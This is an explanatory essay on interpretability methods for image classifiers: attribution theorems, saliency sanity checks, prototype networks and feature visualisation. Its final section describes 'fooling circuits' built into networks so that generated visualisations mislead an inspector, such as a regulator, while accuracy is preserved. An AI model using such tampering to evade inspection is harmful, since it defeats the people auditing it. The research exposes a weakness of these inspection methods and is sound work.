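| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three points lie in the second region, where the score is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Yet $x_2$ looks more important at the first point and less important at the last, because the path from the baseline crosses the other region.

The result has exceptions. It doesn't apply to linear models or to networks without constants, and since the map is short by just one number per region, printing the constant under a gradient map would satisfy both demands. Srinivas and Fleuret instead give every constant inside the network its own share of the score:

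$$S(I; b) = \nabla_I S \cdot I + \nabla_b S \cdot b ,$$

where $b$ now stands for all of those constants. These *full-gradients* meet both demands, but, as the paper acknowledges, the limit returns as soon as someone merges them into a single picture. Neither demand has anything to do with features the image lacks, so a map that met both could still have low feature coverage.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can tell a user how the score would respond to a change in one feature near the image. Would it go up or down, or stay the same? Their theorem covers methods that are additive and also *linear*, in the sense that when a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both. Take any two possible behaviours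 of the score and any way of using the attribution to decide between them. The rates of correct answers for the two behaviours, each measured for the worst classifier with that behaviour, satisfy

$$\text{rate}_1 + \text{rate}_2 \le 1 .$$

Someone who tossed a coin and never looked at the attribution would get 1/2 for each, which is just as good.

Suppose a classifier's score depends on a single feature, and both the feature and the score are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. Additivity then forces the feature's attribution to be 1 in any such classifier. But as the feature increases from 0 to 1, the score could climb steadily in one classifier, reach 1.5 halfway and then fall to 1 in another, and reach 1 halfway and stay level in a third. Increasing the feature slightly above 1 would raise the first score, lower the second and leave the third unchanged.

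The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, and that the possible classifiers include ones that behave in any given way near the image and follow straight lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size can do this. The problem persists for simple functions, even though the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random and a suitable baseline, an additive and linear attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

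The theorem covers the worst case, so the methods might do better on trained networks. To test this, the team trained ten networks on each of several datasets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. On three image collections, including CIFAR-10, every method did about as well as guessing, including gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. Those three sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image test was severe because a single pixel hardly affects a network's output, and it didn't check whether a map correctly highlights a beak.

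The theorem allows several reliable methods. Gradients give the right answer for small enough changes, and most attribution methods work for linear models. One can also query the classifier directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the classifier's score can't change too abruptly. The robin classifier falls outside the theorem because its inputs take only two values, but a similar warning applies to it, since the watermark in Z has an attribution of 7/12 even though removing it changes nothing.

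### Where and what

Mann notes that a saliency map doesn't show whether the colour, shape or texture of a highlighted breast mattered. To find out, someone has to change one of them and keep the others the same, for instance by repainting the breast blue.

Some properties have no location at all. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", which LIME can't explain because no patch is responsible for the sepia tone. Simple formulas show what a gradient map would look like in such cases. If the score is the average brightness of a picture with 50,176 pixels, every pixel has a gradient of $1/50{,}176$, and the map is one flat colour. If the score is the contrast, measured as the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the brightness values $x_i$, the gradient is

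$$\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial x_i} = \frac{x_i - m}{n\,\sigma},$$

where $m$ is the average brightness and $n$ the number of pixels. In a photograph of a blackbird on snow, the bird's pixels are furthest from the average, so the map highlights the bird. A viewer would naturally conclude that the classifier had recognised a bird, when it had only measured contrast.

Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) complain in *MACE* that saliency maps tend to highlight the entire object. In their example, existing methods produced almost the same map of a wolf for "wolf" as for "fox", the class with the second-highest probability. Such maps show that the evidence is somewhere on the animal, but not why one label scored higher than the other. They base this complaint on visual inspection rather than measurements. They propose an auxiliary network that learns several parts for each class and estimates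 whether each part counts for or against that class. For this wolf, only the legs counted in favour of "fox".

Other researchers object that the maps mark too little. In *Signature Activation* (2023), Tello Ayala, Fahed and colleagues trained classifiers to detect lesions in X-ray films of the heart's arteries. Grad-CAM highlighted only patches around the lesions, but the team says the classifiers used the whole vessel, as cardiologists do. Their evidence is that their own method highlights the whole vessel. However, that method separates foreground from background in a late layer's activations without reference to any class, so it can show where the layer responds but not which responses affected the score. Testing whether Grad-CAM omitted a feature the classifier used would require altering the rest of the vessel and checking whether the score changed. The team's hypothetical example of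 a patient with one moderate and one mild lesion is more persuasive. A map for the class "moderate" may correctly leave out the mild lesion, and a doctor who relies on the map may miss it.

### Does the map depend on the classifier?

If maps for different classes look alike, they may reflect the photograph more than the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two ways to test whether this is so. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

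Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten zero when the network was trained on shuffled labels. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a classifier. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signed values lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately, but people could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers were randomized. The formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the bird stays visible whatever the gradient is.

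*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) is the main reply. It points out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and the maps for the trained and random networks may be similar because both are correct. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a correct map would have to change. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. It therefore passes the test on some tasks and fails it on others, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods. For ordinary photographs, a user still can't tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the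 network has learned anything.

Even gradient maps fail a strict version of the test. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a constant to the network's output leaves the gradient unchanged. Adding a constant to one class's score can therefore make the classifier choose that class for many more pictures without changing any of the gradient maps.

Researchers still use the tests, mostly as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first one to a new type of vision transformer and finds that the model's maps change a great deal. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges published criticism of randomising from the last layer down. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, randomising only the final classifier reduced the rank correlation between the original and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.39. For SmoothGrad,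 the correlation was still 0.75, and it fell to about 0.3 only after another large group of layers was randomised. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and advises caution about its apparently good record at locating lesions on leaves.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right because they cannot detect omissions. A method that marked the robin's breast in image A but never its beak would still pass, because its map would change when the classifier's rule was scrambled.

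### Huskies and wolves

Despite these limits, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that explanations of a few images can expose a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct. The other two labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

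| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, and almost half the students had thought of snow before they saw the explanations. But they had also thought of other patterns, and the explanations left them much more certain that snow mattered most.

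This shortcut was unusually easy to find. Snow fills its own region of the image, has a familiar name, and was visible in about half of the photographs. The classifier also had few other features to use, so none could compensate for the snow when LIME greyed it out. The robin classifier's watermark shortcut would be harder to find, since explanations of ten photographs like image A would all mark only the breast and the beak.

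## Real examples and prototypes

Any explanation made of real images depends on how someone chose them. The students who spotted the snow shortcut could easily have missed it if they had seen ten different photographs. Some methods choose typical members of a class without using the network, and some of these also add members that the typical ones represent badly. Other methods use the network to find the images that most activate one of its units or that most influenced its training.

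### Typical images and criticisms

*Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification* (Jacob Bien and Robert Tibshirani, 2011) treats the choice of prototypes as a covering problem. Each candidate prototype covers the images within a fixed distance of it, under a chosen measure of distance between images. A good set of prototypes for "robin" is small and covers most of the robins but few images of other classes. The method assigns a penalty to each prototype, each uncovered robin and each covered image of another class, and searches for the set with the lowest total penalty.

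A set of typical images hides the exceptions. Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, therefore proposed MMD-critic, a program that also selects *criticisms*, meaning images that the prototypes represent badly. It needs a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that is large when two images are alike. The squared "maximum mean discrepancy" between the data $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the prototypes $z_1,\dots,z_m$ is

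$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j).$$

It is small when the prototypes resemble the data without all resembling one another. MMD-critic starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the image that lowers this number most. It then computes

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(x,z_j),$$

which is positive where images like $x$ are commoner in the data than among the prototypes, and negative where they are rarer. The criticisms are images for which $w(x)$ is far from zero in either direction, with a further term in the selection that keeps them different from one another.

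Suppose that 60% of the training pictures for "robin" look like image A, 30% look the same but have no leaves, and 10% have a watermark as well. Let $k$ be 1 for two pictures of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The best three prototypes are two pictures like A and one without leaves, so none has a watermark. $w$ is 0.10 for the watermarked pictures and about −0.07 and −0.03 for the other two kinds, so the first criticism is a watermarked robin.

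This is a gain, but neither step used the classifier. A network that had learned to ignore watermarks would get the same prototypes and criticism if it had the same training pictures. The leaves helped determine which prototypes the program chose, even though they don't affect any score. Such a summary shows what a classifier could have learned from its data, but someone still has to test what it did learn. Computing the kernel from the network's activations instead of the pixels makes the program group images roughly as the network does, but the activations also contain information that has no effect on the "robin" score.

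### Images that excite a unit or influenced training

In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) select prototypes for classifiers that are already trained. They take the output of the last convolutional layer, which has one grid of numbers per channel, and add up each channel's activations over the grid. The five training images with the largest totals are that channel's prototypes. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the prototypes for a blue jay looked random. They attribute this to the training, which spreads each concept over several channels.

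The remedy begins with a measure of *purity*. Let $p$ be the list of all the channels' activations at the position where channel $k$ responds most strongly. The purity of channel $k$ is $p_k/\lVert p\rVert$, which equals 1 if no other channel responds there. The program learns an invertible matrix $U$ that mixes the channels to raise purity, and multiplies the final layer's weights by $U^{-1}$ so that the scores stay the same. For example, if two channels have activations of 3 and 4, the second has a purity of 0.8, and a rotation that turns these values into 0 and 5 raises it to 1. After this step, the images for each channel have something visible in common.

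The two matrices cancel, so the classifier gives the same output for every image whether its prototypes look random or coherent. The choice of $U$ therefore partly determines which pictures a viewer sees. Higher purity makes the pictures easier to read, but it doesn't make them a more accurate account of the classifier. EPIC also shows only the few channels that add the most to the predicted class's score, so it tends to leave out features that count against the class.

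Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask which training images are responsible for a prediction. Let $L$ be the network's error on an image. If someone had left out one training image $z$ of $n$ and retrained, the error on a test image $t$ would change by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where the gradients are with respect to the network's weights and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training error. A large positive value means that $z$ helped. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum at which $H$ is invertible, which holds only roughly for large networks. The result also applies to whole photographs. If a watermarked robin strongly influenced the label of another watermarked picture, the viewer still can't tell whether the watermark or the breast was responsible.

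Searching for similar activations takes less computation and can also link a prediction to the training set. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) retrieve the 50 training images whose activations are closest to those of the classified image, then pair its most important region with the most similar important region among the 50. In one example, a classifier had labelled a zebra "fence". The paired regions showed blue background and grass, which suggests that the network associates these with fences. In a user study, the highlighted regions helped people judge whether the classifier was right about ambiguous pictures, but the same training images without highlights did not. Similar activations don't prove that the network learned a feature from that photograph, so Kenny and colleagues also covered candidate regions in the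 training data and trained the networks further to see which regions the networks needed to stay accurate.

### How ProtoPNet classifies

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built a network that classifies pictures by comparing them with stored examples. They argue that its explanations are better than those of other methods because the network uses them to classify. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

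The network, ProtoPNet, begins with an ordinary convolutional encoder. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each of which holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. ProtoPNet also stores ten vectors for each species, 2,000 in all, which serve as its prototypes. For each prototype it finds the cell with the smallest squared distance $d^2$ and converts that distance into a similarity:

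$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the result finite. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match has a similarity of about 9.2, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. Each species' score is a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities.

During training, the program pulls at least one cell of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all its cells away from the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training photograph of the same species. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement leaves confident, correct predictions unchanged if the prototypes move only a little. Finally, the program adjusts the weights that link prototypes to species, pushing a weight towards zero when it links a prototype to a species other than its own.

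To display a prototype, the software enlarges the prototype's 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the training photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of values. It does the same for the photograph it is classifying and shows the two rectangles side by side. For example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a stored head with a similarity of 6.5 and a stored wing with a similarity of 4.4. The design reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same encoder without prototypes.

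A picture affects ProtoPNet's class scores only through its similarities to 2,000 prototypes, so the full list of prototypes and weights accounts for every influence on a score. No saliency map of a single image can do this. But viewers usually see only the strongest matches, with each prototype shown as a rectangle cut from a photograph instead of a vector.

### The penguin counterexample

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show what can go wrong when an explanation includes only the strongest match. In the example, a small ProtoPNet uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. The table gives each prototype's weights and its similarity to two pictures.

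| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Score for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

The network labels picture 1 "royal penguin" and picture 2 "emperor penguin". In both, the strongest match is the royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8. An explanation that shows only this match is therefore the same for two pictures with different labels, and for picture 2 it shows evidence against the label.

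Their remedy applies abductive explanations to similarities instead of pixels. An *abductive latent explanation* is a set of facts about the network's internal comparisons, and every picture for which those facts hold gets the same label. The simplest version lists the matches from the strongest down, so every unlisted match must have a similarity between zero and that of the weakest listed match. To test a list, the program gives each unlisted match the value in that range that most favours the rival class.

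For picture 1, listing only the royal's beak does not guarantee the label. The unlisted similarities could be as high as 8, and in the worst case the emperor would score 216 and the royal only 120. The next strongest match is the emperor's neck patch, at 3. Once it is listed, no unlisted similarity can exceed 3. The worst case is then 81 for the emperor and 95 for the royal, so the label is certain. The explanation that guarantees "royal penguin" has to include a mark of the *emperor* penguin because the weak match to that mark limits how strong the remaining evidence for an emperor can be.

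A more elaborate version uses the distances between the prototypes. If a cell is 1 away from the royal's beak, and the two beak prototypes are 5 apart, the cell must be between 4 and 6 away from the emperor's beak. One known distance limits many others. The program adds pairs of cells and prototypes until the label is certain, then removes any that turn out to be unnecessary.

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets. The table gives the average size of the explanations for correctly classified images. Most of the tests of pairs used up to five images per class.

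| Collection | Prototypes at the start | Strongest matches needed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 276.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 992.1 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 67.9 | 748.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 394.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 670.9 |

Misclassified pictures needed longer explanations, and for misclassified birds the program had to keep all 98,000 pairs of 49 cells and 2,000 prototypes. Soria and colleagues suggest that the size of an explanation could help flag doubtful predictions. They admit that people can't use explanations this long, but regard the length as a finding about prototype networks rather than a defect of their method.

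They conclude that nearly all the usual explanations, which they take to list ten matches, are misleading. The averages don't quite establish this. The average for cars is 12.3, so many individual cars may have needed ten or fewer. The test is also stricter than it has to be, because it allows any combination of similarities within the limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce. Even picture 2 is only a list of numbers, and nobody has shown a photograph that produces them. Ruling out the impossible combinations would probably shorten the explanations. For birds, however, the gap between 10 and 217 is wide, and a list of ten matches clearly comes with no guarantee.

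### Whether the network compares what the picture shows

The penguin example assumes that the prototype called "royal's beak" responds to beaks. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption by checking whether patches that the network treats as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

For the first question, they took correctly classified pictures of birds and changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, too little for people to notice. The changes were meant to make a prototype of a bird's head match another part of the picture, such as the stomach. An attempt succeeded if it moved the best match of at least one of the five strongest prototypes. This worked for 99.5% of 200 test pictures with a ResNet-18 as the encoder, and for 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such changes reduced these rates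 to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on normal pictures by about 20 percentage points.

Such changes don't happen by accident, so the other experiment matters more in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if photographs came from different sources. Compression leaves artefacts that people barely notice. A ProtoPNet with a ResNet-18 classified 80.2% of test pictures correctly when the pictures had the same mix of compression, but only 44.8% when none had been compressed. If its accuracy on the other 100 species stayed near 80%, it correctly classified only about one in ten pictures of the species whose training photographs were compressed.

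The classifier had learned to use compression as a shortcut, but the explanations still showed heads and wings, with no sign of the shortcut. A patch cut from a compressed photograph contains the artefacts, but a viewer who has no reason to look for them can't tell from the patch that the classifier uses them. Compressing a random half of each species' pictures during training largely removed the problem, with accuracy of about 75% on the mixed test pictures and 76% on the originals. To use this solution, someone must first suspect the artefacts.

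The rectangles may also be in the wrong place. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related network that sends each picture through a decision tree of prototypes. They blacked out up to 2% of a picture, starting with the pixels that the display marked as most important, and measured how much of the similarity remained. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, an average of 98% remained, compared with 99% when they blacked out random pixels, so the display was hardly better than chance. When they chose the pixels with PRP, a method that traces the similarity back through the layers of the encoder, 78% remained.

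Displaying patches in the wrong place can make a sound network look biased. With the standard display, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test pictures appeared to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the patch was on the bird. With PRP, both figures dropped to 0.5%. The difference was small for ProtoPNet, which used photographs cropped closely around the bird. With a ResNet-50, its share of background prototypes fell from 2.1% to 1.4%.

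Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, explain why the display fails. Its rectangle covers about 5% of the photograph, as if each grid cell depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. But in a deep encoder, a cell's *receptive field*, the set of all pixels that can affect it, is much larger. It covered the whole photograph in most of the prototype networks they reviewed, and the smallest average among ProtoPNet's encoders was about 70% of the photograph.

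To measure the consequences, they started from random noise and restored the original pixels in each display's order of importance. In a network based on VGG13 whose cells could each depend on less than 10% of the photograph, they had to restore 84% of the pixels to recover the original similarity when they followed the standard display. When they followed a display based on the receptive fields, they had to restore only 13%.

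A receptive field includes every pixel that can affect a cell, but most of those pixels may matter very little. When Xu-Darme and colleagues ranked pixels by PRP in a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, blacking out less than 2% of the picture removed over 80% of a prototype's similarity. A few pixels can be necessary for a match even if many more are needed to reproduce it. A typical match may therefore not depend on the entire photograph, even though Carmichael and colleagues show that the cell can respond to pixels outside the rectangle.

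### Repaired networks

Defenders of prototype networks reply that these faults come from particular designs and that better designs can correct them. One such design is PixPNet, by Carmichael and colleagues, which takes its cells from an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller, and displays the full receptive field of the matching cell. It also replaces the weights with a sum of the similarities for each species, so the explanation of a score has 10 numbers, where ProtoPNet's would have 4,000.

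The smaller fields reduce accuracy somewhat. The version whose cells depend on under 10% of the photograph classified 75.3% of the birds correctly, and one with fields of 52.5% reached 79.8%. The most accurate version reached 81.8%, but each of its cells can depend on the whole photograph, so it doesn't localise parts in the sense Carmichael and colleagues require. They also found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used accuracy on the test pictures to guide training, so the accuracies they compare with their own may be slightly too high.

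A different form of this problem appears with newer encoders. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), an unmodified ProtoPNet with a vision transformer encoder mostly highlighted the background in two photographs of birds, while the paper's own method highlighted the head, wing, tail and legs. The comparison covers only two photographs. Also, each patch of a vision transformer can draw on all the others from the first layer on, so highlighting a wing or the background doesn't prove that the network relied on that part of the image.

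Even if the display were perfect, a class's ten prototypes might show fewer than ten features. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) describes how the prototypes of a class tend to collapse onto the single most distinctive region, and argues that the pressure to classify correctly outweighs the overlap penalty that many designs add. It proposes a fixed geometric constraint that forces the prototypes apart. If a head alone identifies a species, training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything else. Allen-Zhu and Li's model predicts the same for wheels and headlights. Forcing the prototypes apart makes the network use more features and also gives a fuller explanation.

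A single prototype can also combine several concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows prototypes from PIP-Net, a later design, whose best matches share no single visible property, and describes a way to split such prototypes into their constituent concepts. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that prototypes are vectors not tied to named concepts, so they may capture any pattern that recurs in the data.

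If the parts of an image are labelled, we can at least check where a prototype matches. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) studies networks that detect named concepts and then use them to choose a class. For most of its prototypes, the best-matching location lay inside the region people had marked for the concept. This is encouraging, but the check requires annotated pictures, and people annotate only concepts they have thought of. A match in the right place also doesn't show whether shape, colour or compression produced it. The HIVE user study examined whether viewers can judge such matches at all.

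The latest dispute is about whether to build prototypes into a network or add them afterwards. *OPAL* (2026) argues for building them in, because a method that works with a frozen encoder has to explain features that it cannot improve. That is a good reason when training a new classifier. But someone who needs to know why an existing classifier labels images "robin" has reason to prefer the frozen encoder, because retraining would replace the features they are trying to understand.

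### What "interpretable by design" guarantees

The claim holds for the last step of ProtoPNet. Anyone who has the similarities and the weights can recalculate every class score exactly, so prediction recovery is perfect, and each prototype is the encoder's output for part of a training photograph. The claim doesn't extend to the encoder, which is an ordinary neural network. ProtoPNet compares vectors, and the rectangles are later estimates of which parts of the photographs produced those vectors, so they need the same tests as any other saliency map.

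The full list of prototypes accounts for everything that affects a score, but a prototype's picture may not show everything its vector responds to. A single vector can respond to both a bird's head and the compression of the file, and its picture will suggest only the head. The design makes such a combination easier to investigate once someone suspects it, because an engineer can compress a photograph or repaint the bird's breast and see exactly which similarities change and how much each change moves the score.

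## Images generated to represent a class

Software can build an image from scratch to represent a class, changing the pixels until the classifier gives that class a high score. A prototype can show only what someone has photographed, but a generated image could contain a decision feature that appears in none of the photographs people have looked at. It could also leave out most of the features the classifier uses, because one of them may be enough for a high score.

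### Climbing the class score

Researchers call the procedure *activation maximisation*. It looks for the image

$$I^* = \arg\max_I\,\big[S_c(I) - R(I)\big],$$

where $R$ is a *regulariser*, a penalty for images that the researchers consider implausible. The penalty that Simonyan and colleagues put on large pixel values is one example. The software starts from a blank or random picture and repeats one small step many times:

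$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\,\nabla_I\big[S_c(I) - R(I)\big].$$

A gradient map displays the gradient of the score, and here the software uses that same gradient to change each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the score.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends generating images that raise a network's response because this separates the causes of the response from things that merely accompany them. Most photographs of robins may contain leaves, but if leaves don't raise the robin score, a search for high-scoring images doesn't favor adding them.

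An image generated to represent the robin class may not show a robin. In the smooth version of the robin classifier, each property can be present to any degree between 0 and 1. If the software starts from a blank picture, the gradient is 1 for the watermark and 0 for the breast, beak and feeder, since none of those three raises the score unless another is already there. The software therefore draws a watermark, reaches the maximum score of 1, and stops.

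Starting from noise, with every property at 0.5, makes little difference. All four decision features grow at first, but the watermark grows fastest. When it is complete, the breast has reached only about 0.70 and the beak and feeder about 0.57. All the gradients are then 0, because nothing can raise the score further. If there is a small penalty on the sum of the squared values, it gradually erases the half-drawn bird, which increases the penalty and no longer raises the score.

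This picture would be useful to an engineer checking for shortcuts, because it reveals the watermark, which no explanation of image A could have done. But it shows only one of the class's four decision features. The search found the minimal sufficient set that was easiest to produce, and it would find the same one however many other ways the classifier had of recognising a robin.

### What regularisation adds

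On a real network, a search without a regulariser usually produces noise, a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the network, much like an adversarial example. Olah and colleagues don't claim to fully understand why, but they think an important part of the cause is that many layers skip or merge neighbouring positions, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

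Researchers can suppress the noise in several ways, each of which adds an assumption about pictures that the classifier doesn't make. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels produces smoother images, but it also discourages real edges and fine texture. Researchers can also shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can grow. This would also weaken a feature that the classifier recognises only in one corner. The most realistic pictures come from a *learned prior*, a separate model of what photographs look like. Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear which parts of the picture come from the classifier and which from the prior. If the prior had been trained only on clean bird photographs, the picture generated for our classifier would probably show a robin in a garden and no watermark.

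The choice of coordinates can also affect the result. Olah and colleagues adjust the strength of coarse and fine patterns (the picture's Fourier components) instead of single pixels. This doesn't change which images are best, but it can change which of them the search reaches. Two teams could therefore publish different pictures for the same classifier and objective.

### Several pictures for one class

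Suppose the search for a robin starts from image A instead of a blank picture. The breast and beak already give a score of 1, so the gradient for the watermark is 0, and the search never adds one. The penalty removes the leaves, leaving a breast and a beak. Here, the starting point determines which of the classifier's alternatives appears.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used a variant of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For each class, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs, computed 4,096 activations from a late layer for each photograph, and reduced each set of activations to a point on a plane. They divided the points into ten clusters and averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster. They then generated an image starting from each of these blurred averages.

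The resulting pictures differed widely. For "grocery store", they included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop seen from the car park. For "bow tie", they showed a tie on a white background, ties on one or two people, and ties on cats. A search from a random start has to satisfy all such alternatives at once, which may be why older pictures mixed fragments of red and green peppers. Starting from several random images doesn't solve the problem, since earlier work found that these searches usually end in the same picture.

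Some of the "grocery store" pictures show rows of fruit, and the network labelled two of them "custard apple" and "fig", ranking "grocery store" second. The network does not always assign a regularised picture to the class it was made for.

The clusters describe kinds of photograph, though, and do not explain why the network classifies them as it does. A picture of a cat in a bow tie shows that the network accepts such pictures, but not that the cat affects the classification. The method also cannot show features that are missing from the photographs. The training set in the earlier example has three kinds of robin picture: those like image A, those without leaves, and those with a watermark as well. With a small penalty, searches from two of these kinds give a breast and beak, and a search from the third gives a watermark. The feeder never appears, because no training picture contains one.

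Olah and colleagues generate several pictures together, using an objective that favours differences between them. For each picture, they list how strongly each pair of filters responds in the same places. They then add a *diversity term* to the objective, the negative of the cosine similarity between these lists. In one case, a single picture made for a unit inside a network showed the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The varied set included pictures without eyes, so the unit evidently responded mostly to fur. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

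A diversity term can also reward irrelevant differences. Suppose the software has generated two pictures for the robin classifier, one with a watermark and one with a breast and beak, and now needs a third. A picture of a breast and feeder would score 1 and have a cosine similarity of 0.50 to the second picture. Adding leaves keeps the score at 1 but lowers the similarity to 0.41, so the software adds them. Olah and colleagues report the same fault in actual generated pictures, where unrelated details such as eyes can appear. They also note that clusters of real photographs separate the kinds of image more naturally. Neither method gives a rule for when to stop, and Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of clusters, ten, themselves.

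### Circuits that fool the search

These methods assume that the classifier treats a generated picture much as it treats a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks for which this is false. Their *fooling circuit* makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs but produce a picture of a doughnut. Let $F$ be the activation of an existing feather unit and $D$ that of a doughnut unit. A small extra classifier gives $E=1$ for a natural photograph and $E=0$ for a picture that the search is working on. With a very large constant $k$, the new unit computes

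$$A = \max(0,\ D - kE) + \max\big(0,\ F - k(1-E)\big).$$

For a photograph, the doughnut term is zero and $A=F$, while during the search $A=D$. The extra classifier's task is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues put such circuits throughout the last layer of Inception-V1, an older convolutional network, so that the picture generated for each class was that of another class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make the units produce any picture, including the *Mona Lisa*. Another method relies on the fact that generated pictures usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. They added units that are inactive for every training image and respond only to such extreme activation. All 512 units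 in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced almost the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Such tampering could matter to a regulator who uses generated pictures to inspect a company's model. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this scenario may rarely be plausible. They present the circuits mainly to prove that a generated picture can be unrelated to how a network processes photographs.

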